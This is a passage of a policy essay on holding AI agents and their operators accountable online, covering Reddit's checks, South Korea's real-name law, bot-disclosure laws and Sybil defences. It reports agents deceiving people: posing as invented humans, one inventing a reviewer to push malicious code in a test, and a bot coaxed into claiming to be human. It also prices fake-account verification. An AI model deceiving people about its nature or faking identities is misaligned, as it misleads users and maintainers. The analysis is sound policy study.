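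Reddit banned the accounts. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, condemned the experiment on moral and legal grounds, and the company sent the researchers formal legal demands, according to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university gave the principal investigator a warning but stood by its approval of the study. The university also promised to review how it assesses such projects. The researchers decided not to publish, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). The moderators rejected the argument that the work was necessary, noting that OpenAI had studied persuasion with data from the same forum without experimenting on its users.

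A ban alone would have had little effect on the researchers, since the experiment was already over. The other consequences were possible because the researchers belonged to a university that could warn them and that Reddit could threaten. As with the UK AI Security Institute's test, people could hold the operator responsible only after it had come forward, and a marketing agency doing the same thing would have had no reason to e-mail the moderators.

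### Reddit's checks on suspicious accounts

Reddit can see much more about a pseudonymous account than its users can. In 2021 its spam filter accidentally sent internal notes to a volunteer moderator's phone app. *A peek into Reddit's anti-spam internals* (lyra, 2026) shows that such a note contained the account's age, its score from other users' votes, the number of complaints, the internet provider, the e-mail domain, and technical details of the browser. Volunteer moderators normally see almost none of this. A few volunteers on Wikipedia can compare accounts themselves, but Reddit's moderators have to rely on the company to do it.

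By March 2026 Reddit had begun asking some accounts to prove that a person was behind them. It asks only when it already suspects that an account has no person behind it, according to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026). In July the company reported that its updated AI systems were stopping about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day (Hutchinson, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*, 2026).

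Checking only suspicious accounts means that most users never have to prove anything. But an agent that behaves unremarkably may never face the check, and one that does could pass if its operator completes the check in person. The Zurich researchers, who were already reading each comment before it was posted, could have done this.

### South Korea's real-name law

South Korea introduced its real-name law in response to online abuse by people. Around 2005, anonymous users revealed the identities of several people online and attacked them. *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) also mentions a series of celebrity suicides that people linked to malicious comments. The conservative Grand National Party had tried to introduce a real-name system in 2003 but failed because of public opposition, according to *South Korea* (Global Voices, 2012). The country already required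 real names for comments on election-related sites when it passed the broader law in January 2007.

South Korea's real-name law, as described in a 2012 decision by the Constitutional Court of Korea, required users to verify their identity before posting on a large site. They most often did this through a credit-rating agency, which checked their name and resident registration number, a number the state issues to every citizen. The site had to keep the record until six months after the post came down, which could mean keeping it indefinitely. A site that defied an order to comply risked a fine of up to 30 million won.

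"Real-name law" is a slightly misleading label, because users could still post under a nickname, while the site kept a table linking each nickname to the user's legal identity. Helsingius had kept a similar table at anon.penet.fi, but his contained only e-mail addresses, and nobody had ordered him to create it.

The law covered 35 websites in 2007 and 153 after the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users in 2009. The regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, excluded blogs and social networks on the grounds that they were private. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012) noted that Facebook and Twitter were therefore exempt, while Korean services such as Cyworld and Naver had to comply.

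The law does not seem to have achieved much. The commission's own research, submitted to the court, gave no evidence of a significant fall in defamatory or insulting posts. The commission was defending the law and would surely have produced better figures if it had them. The effect on participation is harder to establish. Media Today, a news site that challenged the law, told the court that the inconvenience of verification had driven users away and cut its income. It had an interest in saying so, but the court also found that Korean users were moving to foreign sites and that people asked for a registration number would probably often choose not to post.

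These findings suggest that a record in a company's files is a weak deterrent when people seldom expect anyone to use it. They don't prove that being identifiable has no effect on behavior, since some abusive users may have moved to exempt sites and others may have known that the police rarely pursue an insult.

However, the records attracted thieves. In July 2011, hackers stole the names, phone numbers, resident registration numbers and other details of about 35 million users of Cyworld and its sister site Nate, in a country of some 49 million people. The law was partly to blame because it required large sites to verify identities and keep the records, although Korean websites had been collecting these numbers before 2007. The theft also weakened the law, because anyone with another person's name and number could try to pass the check. If they succeeded, the record would point to an innocent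 person.

### Why the court struck the law down

On 23 August 2012 all eight judges held the law unconstitutional. They accepted that the state may try to reduce online abuse and that identifying users was a suitable way to try, but objected that the law restricted far more speech than it needed to.

The court reasoned that the state had milder tools. Investigators could trace an offender through an IP address, sites could take down illegal posts, and victims could sue. An offender might avoid being traced by using someone else's computer, but they might also get around the real-name law by using someone else's registration number. The court also criticised the law's breadth, saying it treated citizens "as if they are all potential wrongdoers". The law covered most major websites all year round, regardless of what people were writing, and its literal wording required sites to verify even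 people who only read.

The judges then weighed the law's benefits against its harms. They found little benefit, given the commission's research and how easily users could move to a foreign site. The harms they identified included the loss of anonymous speech, which lets people without power criticise those who have it. They also counted the risk of leaks, the chance that police would use the data for other purposes, and the exclusion of foreigners and overseas Koreans who had no registration number.

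Most of this reasoning is persuasive, but the court may have been too optimistic about tracing people afterwards, since an IP address does little to identify someone who uses Tor or rents a server abroad.

South Korea kept some forms of identification. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013* reported that most websites could no longer collect ID numbers, but mobile phone companies still did. The Constitutional Court later upheld identity checks on public institutions' message boards by five votes to four, according to Choi's *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*.

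South Korea's 2007 real-name law would have worked best on careless operators of AI agents. The marketer behind Tessa Quill could have verified an account once and then handed it to the agent, since the law checked who registered the account, not who or what posted from it. If the marketer had used a genuine identity on a Korean site, the rival firm would at least have had a name to pursue, which neither Wikipedia nor Reddit would have given it. An operator who expected trouble could have used a stolen identity or posted from abroad.

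### How much a history is worth

Some people argue that a pseudonym with a history provides enough accountability without any of this. Data from Wikipedia offer some support. In Tran and colleagues' blind review, 92.7% of edits from accounts that had edited before did no damage, compared with 64.6% of first edits. Part of the gap must come from selection, because vandals get blocked and the better contributors remain. The figures can still help a reader decide which edits to check first, but they can't show that the fear of losing a reputation keeps people honest.

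The argument depends on account histories being slow to build and painful to lose. A person who is banned after editing Wikipedia for five years can't get those years back. An agent's operator loses much less, because the agent can open a new account and make small, useful edits day and night until it looks like a reliable contributor. It can do this on twenty accounts at once. The operator pays for computing, and perhaps for getting past a sign-up check, but spends little of their own time. Whether a site can make new accounts hard enough to get to deter this, without shutting out ordinary newcomers, is a separate problem.

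An operator can also buy a reputation instead of building one. Novaknown reports that old Reddit accounts are for sale and that upvotes cost about two cents each, so roughly 40 cents buys enough to lift a planted post into the range that chatbots quote. Whoever buys an account also gets its history, which someone else built. Even an honestly earned record can mislead, because it shows how an account has behaved, not who runs it. A user who looked up one of the Zurich accounts could have read months of civil, well-argued comments without learning that the survivor who supposedly wrote them was invented.

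Reputation also restrains only people who want to stay in a community. MJ Rathbun's public history gave Shambaugh no remedy, because the operator had no standing in Shambaugh's community to lose. Wikipedia's bot policy handles this weakness better than an ordinary pseudonym does, because it ties each bot to an experienced editor's account, and the editor can't repair a damaged reputation by replacing the bot. For this to work on AI agents, a site would have to reject every agent that nobody vouches for, so it would need to recognise agents that pose as people.

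## Laws that require bots to disclose themselves

Bot-disclosure laws require agents to say what they are, which would make them much easier for sites such as Wikipedia to recognise. California passed one in 2018, when most bots followed scripts, and Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are a non-binding interpretation of Article 50, go further than any of the laws below because they also call for an agent to disclose whom it is acting for.

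| Rule | Whom it binds | What triggers the duty | What people must learn | Enforcement | Names the principal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, 2018 | Anyone using a bot | Intent to mislead someone about the bot's nature and its message, to promote a sale or sway a vote | That it is a bot | No enforcer or penalty of its own | No |
| California's AB 410 (never passed) | Anyone whose bot communicates autonomously | First contact, if a reasonable person could take the bot for a human | That it is a bot, with a truthful answer to anyone who asks | State and local prosecutors; $1,000 per violation | No |
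| Maine, 2025 | Anyone using a bot in trade with consumers | The bot could pass for a human | That no human is on the other side | Maine's Unfair Trade Practices Act | No |
| Utah, amended 2025 | Sellers and regulated professionals using generative AI | A clear question from the consumer; for professionals, any high-risk interaction | That it is AI | State consumer-protection division; up to $2,500 per violation | No |
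| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Providers of AI systems | The system is meant to interact directly with people, unless its nature is obvious | That it is AI | National authorities and the EU's AI Office; up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | No |
| Commission guidelines, 2026 (not binding) | Providers of AI agents | Contact with a person is reasonably likely | That it is AI, and on whose behalf it acts | None of their own | Yes |

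### California's intent requirement

To win a case under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, a prosecutor would have to prove all of the following:

1. The defendant used a bot to communicate online with a person in California.
2. The defendant intended to mislead that person about the bot's artificial identity.
3. The purpose was to deceive the person knowingly about the content of the message.
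4. The aim was to encourage a purchase or sale, or to influence a vote.

A defendant who clearly disclosed that the account was a bot is not liable.

Tessa Quill, the hypothetical agent that recommends water filters on a home-repair forum, shows how much the third condition matters. The other conditions are fairly easy to prove, because the marketer gave the account a human name and wants to sell filters. But if the marketer believes the filters are good, the posts mislead readers about who is writing, not about the product. The agent's false claim that a rival's filters leach lead is deceptive content, but the marketer did not know the agent would make it. DLA Piper's *AI disclosure laws on commercial chatbot interactions are on the rise* (2026) warns that such facts may often be hard to prove.

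California's bot disclosure law doesn't affect most harmless bots. Schwartz (2019) noted that it is unlikely to affect public-service bots because they don't try to influence purchases or votes. The law also imposes no duties on platforms. Since it doesn't specify who enforces it, state lawyers would presumably have to rely on California's general laws against unfair business practices.

California is stricter about automated telephone calls. Before an automatic dialling machine plays its message, a live person must give the name, address and telephone number of any business the call is made for, and say whether the message uses an artificial voice. The state therefore already requires a machine's principal to identify itself, although this rule covers only calls and was written for businesses that can hardly claim a need to hide.

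### The bill that dropped intent

Assembly member Lori Wilson tried to widen the law with the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 410* (2025), which would have removed the intent requirement and the limit to sales and votes. Anyone using a bot to communicate autonomously would have had to ensure that the bot disclosed its nature at first contact, answered truthfully when asked, and did not try to mislead people about its nature. The bill covered only bots that a reasonable person could believe were human, which excluded cartoon characters in video games.

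The word "autonomously" created another exemption. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *AB 410* (2025), Wilson accepted the word to exclude bots under some form of human oversight. The University of Zurich researchers who posted as invented people on Reddit deceived their readers, but they would probably have been exempt because one of them read every comment before it went out.

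The Assembly passed the bill by 77 votes to 2 in June 2025. A Senate committee held it on 29 August, as LegiScan's *CA AB410* (2025) records, and it went no further, so the 2018 law kept its intent requirement.

### Maine, Utah and the laws of 2026

Maine's law, in force since September 2025, does not require proof of intent, but it covers only bots used in trade with consumers. A case can succeed without proof that anyone was misled or lost money. Tessa Quill's marketer would probably have to add a label in Maine, though the law does not specify when or how often the label must appear.

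Utah's rule for ordinary sales is weaker because sellers have to disclose their use of AI only if the consumer asks. *State Chatbot Laws Are Moving From Transparency to Risk Management*, by the law firm Wiley, explains that the request must be "clear and unambiguous", and that a seller whose AI identifies itself at the outset and throughout avoids the penalty. Professionals in regulated occupations must disclose without being asked when they use AI for high-risk matters such as health or legal advice. A rule that requires people to ask works fairly well for a customer who suspects they are talking to a bot, but it does little on a forum, where hundreds of people may read a recommendation and nobody thinks to ask whether a person wrote it.

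Most of the newer state laws deal with companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve such laws by September 2026, most of them due to take effect in 2027. Several require repeated reminders that the user is talking to a bot. Washington's, for example, requires one at the start of a conversation and another every three hours, or every hour for a minor. These laws regulate what a company tells its own users, and many exempt business tools, so they would rarely help someone who encounters another person's agent on a coding site.

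New York added a stricter law on 28 October 2026. From January, companion chatbots may not pretend to be human when they talk to anyone under 18. This rule has led to a requirement for age checks. LaCasse, in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, reports that providers will have to check users' ages by several methods, at least one of which must work without government identification, and then delete the data. If companies comply, deletion should prevent the kind of permanent record that hackers stole in South Korea.

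Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that Congress had done little to regulate AI. The main federal rule is still the Federal Trade Commission Act's general ban on deceiving consumers. According to DLA Piper, this ban requires a business to disclose a chatbot only if customers would not expect one and knowing about it could affect their decisions about a product.

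### What EU law requires and what the guidelines add

If an AI system is meant to interact directly with people, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires its provider to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. This does not apply if the fact is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", or if the law authorises the system for investigating crime. Under Article 50(5), the information must be clear and given no later than the first contact.

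The Act never uses the word "agent", as the law firm Bird & Bird pointed out in Conventus Law (2026). The Commission's guidelines cover agents in one long paragraph, which applies to those that handle correspondence, negotiate or buy things, even if they reach people through other agents. Providers often can't predict whom an agent will meet. In that case, under the guidelines, they must build it to disclose itself wherever contact with a person is reasonably likely. Bird & Bird considered this a meaningful expansion of the law, from interactions that are certain to those that are plausible.

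The same paragraph says that agents must disclose "the person on whose behalf they are acting", but the guidelines describe themselves as non-binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with AI, and it is hard to read a duty to name the principal into that. The guidelines are also inconsistent on this point. Their paragraph on the content of the notice mentions only the system's artificial nature, and their sample label, "You are interacting with an AI system", does not name the principal. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a list of common questions, does not mention naming the principal either, nor does AKOS's *Interactive AI systems that interact directly with individuals* (2026), a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator.

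The guidance may still influence what companies build. Bird & Bird expected national authorities to follow it closely, and William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026) states without qualification that agents must disclose whom they act for. A provider whose agents did not disclose this would be taking a risk, though it would have a good argument in court.

The guidelines also had no formal effect when Article 50 began to apply. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) postponed their adoption until translations were ready. The Commission's official web page for the text, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted when last updated on 5 November.

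Under the guidelines, a line in the terms and conditions is not sufficient notice by itself, nor is an invisible watermark, the word "assistant", or a statement such as "this system uses LLMs". An agent must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks. The exception for obvious cases applies only where there is "almost no doubt left".

Anyone can complain to a national authority about a breach. Fines can reach €15 million or, for a company, 3% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The fines do not go to the person the agent deceived, whereas California's law on companion chatbots lets people sue if a violation has injured them.

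### Who is the provider of a hobbyist's agent?

Article 50(1) of the AI Act binds only the "provider" of an AI system, which is whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market or into service under their own name or trademark, even for free. The provider is not necessarily the company that serves the model. Article 50(1) does not bind the "deployer", the person or organisation that uses the system, which is usually the operator.

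Suppose a hobbyist in Lyon downloads an open-source agent program, connects it to a commercial model, writes a personality file and lets the agent operate on a coding site. Three parties could be the provider.

The project that publishes the program is the party most likely to be covered by Article 50 of the EU AI Act. An open-source licence does not exempt an AI system from Article 50, but it does exempt a component, such as a tool or model that someone else builds into a system. The publisher could argue that a program with no model inside is only a component. That argument seems weak if the program starts working as an agent once the user enters a password for a model.

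The company that serves the model has a better defence, because Article 50 covers systems and does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models. The Commission only encourages model companies to help with disclosure. A company that sells its own finished agent, however, is that agent's provider.

The hobbyist could also be the provider, most plausibly if they assembled the agent from separate parts. Someone who modifies an existing system and puts it into service under their own name becomes the provider of a new one. But the Commission's example is a company that adds training data, and adding a personality file is a much smaller change. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, but only from a deployer's duties.

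If the publisher is the provider, it can comply by building in an instruction for the agent to introduce itself as AI. The hobbyist can then delete the instruction, since Article 50(1) doesn't require a deployer to keep it. If a commercial agent disclosed itself through code the customer can't edit, the disclosure would be much harder to remove. Provider duties can therefore lead to disclosure even when an operator is uncooperative, but only if the operator uses a closed product. To treat the hobbyist as the provider, an authority would first have to identify them.

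### MJ Rathbun under these laws

MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh on its blog in February 2026, acted before Article 50 applied. A similar agent today would break few of these rules. MJ Rathbun was not selling anything or trying to sway an election, so the California, Maine and Utah laws would not apply. AB 410 would have required a disclosure that the agent had already made.

Article 50(1) would apply to Rathbun's comments on GitHub, because the Commission's guidelines list coding agents that talk to people among the systems it covers. Rathbun's account identified it as an OpenClaw agent. Shambaugh understood what that meant, but a reader who had never heard of OpenClaw might not have, and the Commission does not accept labels that only name the underlying technology. The provider might therefore have needed a plainer label, although Shambaugh did not need one to know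 that Rathbun was an AI agent.

The blog post raises a separate question, because reading a post isn't interacting with its author. Article 50(4) requires deployers to label AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Rathbun's operator denied having read the post before publication, so that exception would not apply. It is debatable whether a quarrel over rejected code is a matter of public interest.

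The operator would probably qualify for the personal exemption anyway by claiming that the "social experiment" was a hobby. Bird & Bird reported that the Commission's stricter draft guidelines of May 2026 denied this exemption to someone who shares a deepfake of a local mayor on social media to criticise policy. The final guidelines instead list deepfakes that individuals spread on social media "in their personal capacity" as an example of exempt use.

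Only the non-binding request to name the principal is relevant to what Shambaugh wanted to know. Even that request would have helped only if the answer was honest, and Wikipedia's editors could not check the answer TomWikiAssist gave.

### An agent posing as several people

The agent that invented "Lena Brandt" during the UK AI Security Institute's test did what these laws are supposed to prevent. California's law would not have covered it, because that law applies to bots used to influence a sale or a vote, and this agent was trying to get a maintainer to accept malicious code. The law also requires that the person using the bot intended to mislead, which the institute did not. As agents get better at inventing their own deceptions, a law that depends on the operator's intent will cover fewer of them.

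AB 410 would have worked better, because it required the user to ensure that the bot told the truth. Article 50(1) would also apply if a company in the EU released such an agent today. Each invented reviewer would have to disclose that it was an AI when it first contacted each person, and again if the person asked. The Act exempts systems built purely for scientific research. It also exempts testing before release, but the Commission does not apply that exemption to tests in real-world conditions.

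If both accounts had been labeled "AI agent", the maintainer would have known that the recommendations came from machines, but not that the same machine was behind both accounts. The maintainer could have seen the connection if both accounts had truthfully named the same principal.

The Tessa Quill case is the easiest to decide under EU law. The marketer acts professionally, so the personal exemption does not apply. The post about lead probably concerns consumer safety, which the Commission counts as a matter of public interest, so the marketer would have to label it. The filter company might have no such duty, because the guidelines do not treat a company as a deployer if it only commissions advertising and leaves all decisions about AI to the agency. If the company controlled how the marketer used the agent, it would be the deployer itself.

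### Do agents disclose, and does it change anything?

The AI Agent Index found that 21 of 30 prominent products had no documented practice of disclosing by default, which suggests that providers had a lot to change before August 2026. This is weak evidence about compliance, because the survey was done before the duty began and a product may disclose even if its documentation doesn't mention it. The unlabelled edits that the Wikimedia Foundation attributed to OpenAI's agents are more direct evidence that a well-known company's agents can go undisclosed.

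An instruction to disclose can also fail. The Assembly committee describes a 2024 WIRED test in which testers easily persuaded a customer-service bot from Bland AI to claim to be human, even though it had instructions to say that it was AI. Models have improved since then, but in 2026 Mythos 5 posed as two developers without anyone persuading it to.

Older experiments suggest why operators might avoid a label. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues studied sales calls to more than 6,200 customers. A chatbot that did not say it was a bot sold as much as proficient human staff, but disclosure at the start of the call cut purchases by almost 80%. In *Behavioural Evidence for a Transparency–Efficiency Tradeoff in Human–Machine Cooperation* (2019), Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues had people play a repeated game in which both players gain by cooperating. Bots were better than humans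 at getting people to cooperate, but lost this advantage when people knew they were playing with bots. Both experiments predate the everyday use of chatbots, and customers may react less strongly now.

A label doesn't always make people more sceptical. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which about 1,600 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy. Most participants who saw a label believed it, but they changed their views about as much as people who saw none. Labels may matter more in sales calls because those depend on trust in the caller, whereas readers can judge a policy argument on its content. If so, a label would have mattered more to the Reddit users who believed they were hearing from a sexual assault survivor than to someone reading an impersonal argument.

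### Unmasking people to find bots

Madeline Lamo and Ryan Calo, who study technology law, argued in *Regulating Bot Speech* (2019) that enforcing bot disclosure laws could expose anonymous people, even though a label that says "bot" does not name anyone. To punish an undisclosed bot, the state first has to establish that the account is a bot, and the easiest way for a human to prove otherwise is to reveal who they are.

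Suppose a woman posts forty times a day, under a pseudonym, about safety violations at her former workplace. The company complains that the account is an undisclosed bot. The prosecutor can't tell from the posts whether it is, so he obtains an unmasking order and finds that she writes them herself. He drops the case because she has broken no law, but her name is now in a file that her former employer would like to see. When Johan Helsingius gave Finnish police one user's address, private investigators acted on it the same day.

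This danger grows as bots become harder to detect. The Assembly committee cites a study in which most of about 1,000 participants could not tell human posts from a bot's. If readers and prosecutors can't recognise bots, they will suspect more humans. A law that covers every bot also gives more people grounds to complain than one that covers only fraudulent sales.

Some measures could reduce the need to identify people when enforcing bot disclosure laws. The EU places its main duty on providers, so an authority can test a company's agent without asking who its users are, but this works only when the provider is known. Legislators could also bar prosecutors from seeking an account holder's name until they have strong evidence of automation, such as 59 hours of uninterrupted activity. Proof of personhood might let people show that they are human without giving their names.

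Oakland Privacy, a Californian campaign group, opposed AB 410, arguing that people use aliases to avoid harassment or losing their jobs, that whistleblowing mostly relies on anonymity, and that whistleblowers will eventually use bots. It cited a member's "surveillance bot", which posted a notice whenever a local council's agenda included surveillance technology. The group preferred the 2018 law's focus on deception for money or votes but was open to adding other deceptive uses.

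The bill would have burdened that bot very little, since it never hid that it was a bot. A whistleblower's bot could also have said "I am a bot" without naming its owner. Oakland Privacy's concern applies much more strongly to the Commission's guidelines. If a whistleblower in the EU used an agent that followed them literally, the agent would tell every journalist it contacted whom it was working for. The guidelines' paragraph on agents does not specify whether a pseudonym would be enough.

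### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to silence it. The digital-rights group EFF relied on the limit on compelled speech in a letter about AB 410, arguing that a disclosure rule for all bots, rather than only malicious or deceptive ones, served no significant interest and was unconstitutional. Some chatbots only deliver answers that a person wrote in advance, and EFF said that humans also code the more sophisticated ones.

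The committee replied that the connection between programmer and output is much looser in a modern AI model, which can produce sentences that nobody planned. It drew on a 2024 opinion in which Supreme Court Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that technology may weaken the link between what a system does and a human's right to speak. On this view, MJ Rathbun's operator, who denied having read the attack before it was published, would have a weak argument that labeling it restricts the operator's own speech. A dissident who dictates every argument and uses an agent only to post them would have a much stronger one. The committee conceded that its bill could affect free speech where a bot closely follows a person's message.

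It also argued that people have an important interest in knowing whether they are talking to a machine, and that the bill did not otherwise restrict what a bot could say. It added that courts routinely uphold disclosure rules, quoting a 2018 appeal court ruling that let New York demand charities' donor lists. That ruling is weaker support than it appears, because the Supreme Court struck down a similar Californian demand in 2021, in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*.

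A short factual label still seems fairly easy to defend, at least for agents that act without supervision, but a duty to name the principal would be much harder in the United States. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required names on campaign leaflets. A state that copied the Commission's guidance for political agents would have to explain why a leaflet written by software is different.

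## Limiting how many accounts one person can hold

An agent that correctly labels itself as AI may still be running fifty accounts that seem to have different owners. Websites have long tried to limit each person's accounts, usually by asking new users for something that is hard to get twice, such as a phone number. Determined people got around these checks, but they had to run the accounts by hand or with crude software. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) warn in *Personhood credentials* that AI can run such accounts cheaply and convincingly. They propose that people carry a digital proof that they are human, which sites could use to limit accounts without learning anyone's name.

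### Why one party can pose as many

In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur (2002) proved that a computer can't reliably determine from messages alone how many separate parties it is dealing with. Without a trusted authority to vouch for newcomers, it can either test them itself or rely on parties it has already accepted to vouch for them.

A test can show that two accounts have different owners only if one owner could not pass it twice. Douceur considered tests of computing power, storage and communication. In the computing test, a forum sends each applicant a random number *y*. The applicant must find two more numbers, *x* and *z*, so that putting all three through a scrambling function gives a result ending in *n* zeros. This takes trial and error, and each extra zero doubles the expected work, but the forum can check an answer almost instantly.

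An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest applicant can pass as ρ applicants. A forum that wants to admit people with old phones has to set a puzzle those phones can solve, so someone who rents as much computing power as 500 old phones can pass as 500 people. Even this limit holds only if everyone is tested at the same time, which a forum that accepts new members every day can't do. If applicants are tested at different times, an attacker can solve one puzzle, open an account, and use the same machine for the next puzzle, with no limit on the number of accounts.

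Vouching has a similar weakness. If the forum admits anyone five members vouch for, an attacker who gets five accounts admitted can use them to vouch for any number of others.

Douceur concluded that a system without an authority can prevent Sybil attacks only under three conditions: all parties have nearly equal resources, everyone checks all newcomers simultaneously, and the number of vouchers required exceeds the number of dishonest parties. He considered these conditions unrealistic for any large system. He also noted that many systems rely implicitly on an authority, for example by treating each IP address as a separate user. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that an authority must still ensure that each party gets exactly one identity, and that Douceur gave no method for this.

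### What free names cost newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied who is harmed when people can change their names for free. In their model, players meet at random, and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets any points. Everyone can see the history attached to each name.

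When players in a repeated game have permanent names, they can punish a cheat in the next round, and nearly everyone cooperates. A cheat who can freely change names can avoid punishment by coming back as a newcomer. Veterans can discourage this by treating newcomers badly at first, so that nobody gains by starting again, but honest newcomers then suffer for what others did under discarded names. On eBay, for example, a seller might post goods to an established buyer immediately but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear.

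Friedman and Resnick proved that no stable arrangement does significantly better than this in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes. If a fraction α of the players leaves each round and new ones replace them, the average payoff per round falls from 1 to about

1 − α/(2 − α).

The loss is about 5% when a tenth of the players leave each round and 11% when a fifth do. A real forum is more complicated than this game, but the model explains why so many sites hold a newcomer's first posts for review. AI agents probably increase the loss, because sites need a longer probation to deter the agents' operators, and waiting burdens people much more than it burdens agents.

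An entry fee could replace the bad treatment of newcomers, but it affects rich and poor differently. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a given fee hurts a poor player 100 times as much as a wealthy one. Cheating once earns an extra point, so the fee has to take at least one point from a wealthy player to deter cheating. A poor player would lose 100 points to the same fee and can expect to earn only about ten by staying for ten rounds, so poor players stay away.

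Friedman and Resnick preferred "once-in-a-lifetime" pseudonyms. A trusted intermediary would certify one per person in each community, without learning which pseudonym the person had chosen. They compared the method to signing a sealed envelope with carbon paper inside, which copies the signature onto a letter the signer can't read. However, the intermediary could guess who owned a new pseudonym if it appeared just after the intermediary had signed an envelope. The scheme also assumes that the intermediary already knows who everyone is, so it doesn't address how to establish that two applicants are different people.

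### Where the usual checks break

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask users to read distorted letters or pick out traffic lights, rely on human perception being scarce. AI can now solve them. Adler and colleagues note that even before it could, bots could forward the puzzles to people who solved them for a fraction of a cent each.

Computing puzzles are a poor defence against agents in particular, because an operator who rents servers to run agents has more computing power than most honest users. Payments make mass registration more expensive, but they exclude poorer users and don't deter people whose abuse is profitable enough. A site can ask for a valid credit card without charging it, but people can get around this with virtual cards. A deposit that well-behaved users get back would be fairer than a fee, though Friedman and Resnick point out that a central authority would have to decide who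 forfeits it.

*SybilGuard* (Yu and colleagues, 2008) uses a network of people who trust one another to limit an attacker's influence. An attacker can create thousands of accounts that befriend each other, but needs real people to befriend them too. The fake accounts therefore tend to have few links to everyone else, and software can limit how many accounts it accepts through those links. This defense is weaker now that an agent can hold friendly conversations with thousands of people at once, because making friends no longer has to take a person's time. It also makes honest newcomers who know nobody look suspicious.

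Ford and Strauss (2008) argue that accountability usually fails because online identities are disposable, not because they are anonymous. They propose "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each gets one pseudonym. If every party happens at the same time, nobody can attend two, which satisfies Douceur's requirement for simultaneous tests. But an attacker could pay strangers to attend, or a dishonest organiser could invent guests. Parties also exclude people who can't travel, and a dissident may not want to be seen at one.

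States limit how many identity documents they issue, but websites usually see only a picture of the document. Adler and colleagues report that AI can fake a selfie with a matching driving licence, and that criminals can buy photographs of real people holding up their passports. A site that checks the details with the state gets stronger evidence but also learns the user's legal name, which creates the same kind of records that hackers stole under South Korea's real-name law. About 850 million people have no official identity document.

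### When fake accounts pay

The most common check is a code that the site texts to each new user's phone. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards receive these codes and sell them to people who want fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* introduced an index of the vendors' prices in December 2025. Over the year to July 2025, one verification cost an average of $0.08 in Russia, $0.10 in the UK, $0.26 in the US, $3.24 in Australia and $4.93 in Japan. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring photo ID.

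An attack is profitable if the gain per account, *G*, exceeds the cost per working account, *C*. If each verification attempt costs *p* and works with probability *s*, and the buyer also pays for failures, then *C* = *p*/*s*. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts through two large vendors, they succeeded 21% of the time with one and over 90% with the other. The difference arose largely because websites can recognise many virtual phone numbers, while a physical SIM looks like an ordinary customer's.

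Suppose the marketer behind Tessa Quill wants 1,000 accounts to recommend the water filters. Each extra sale earns $20 after running costs, and it takes 40 fake accounts to produce one sale before the forum closes them. *G* is therefore $0.50. If the two success rates also apply elsewhere, the results are:

| Numbers bought | Price per attempt | Success rate | Cost per working account | Result for 1,000 accounts |
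|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | $0.10 | 90% | $0.11 | $389 profit |
| American, better vendor | $0.26 | 90% | $0.29 | $211 profit |
| American, worse vendor | $0.26 | 21% | $1.24 | $738 loss |
| Japanese | $4.93 | 90% | $5.48 | $4,978 loss |

The price of Japanese numbers protects the forum only if it accepts only Japanese numbers. If it also accepts British ones, the marketer will buy those, so the price of the cheapest numbers a site accepts largely determines how well the check works. Higher prices also do little against a fraudster who makes $50 from each account. The forum can instead reduce *G* by finding fake accounts sooner. If it closed them after half as many sales, *G* would fall to $0.25, and the marketer would no longer profit from buying American numbers.

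The price of fake accounts responds to demand as well as to regulation. In the month before 61 national elections, the average price rose by 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, where other users can see which country a number comes from. The UK outlawed SIM farms in April 2025, but DomainTools' *Account Farmers and Sellers* (2026) found in August 2026 that markets for ready-made accounts were still expanding.

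### How World ID recognises a second attempt

World ID tries to limit accounts by relying on the fact that each person has only one body. World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, offers three levels of verification: a selfie, a government ID, or an iris scan by a device called the Orb (Axios, *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, 2026). Each website chooses which level it requires.

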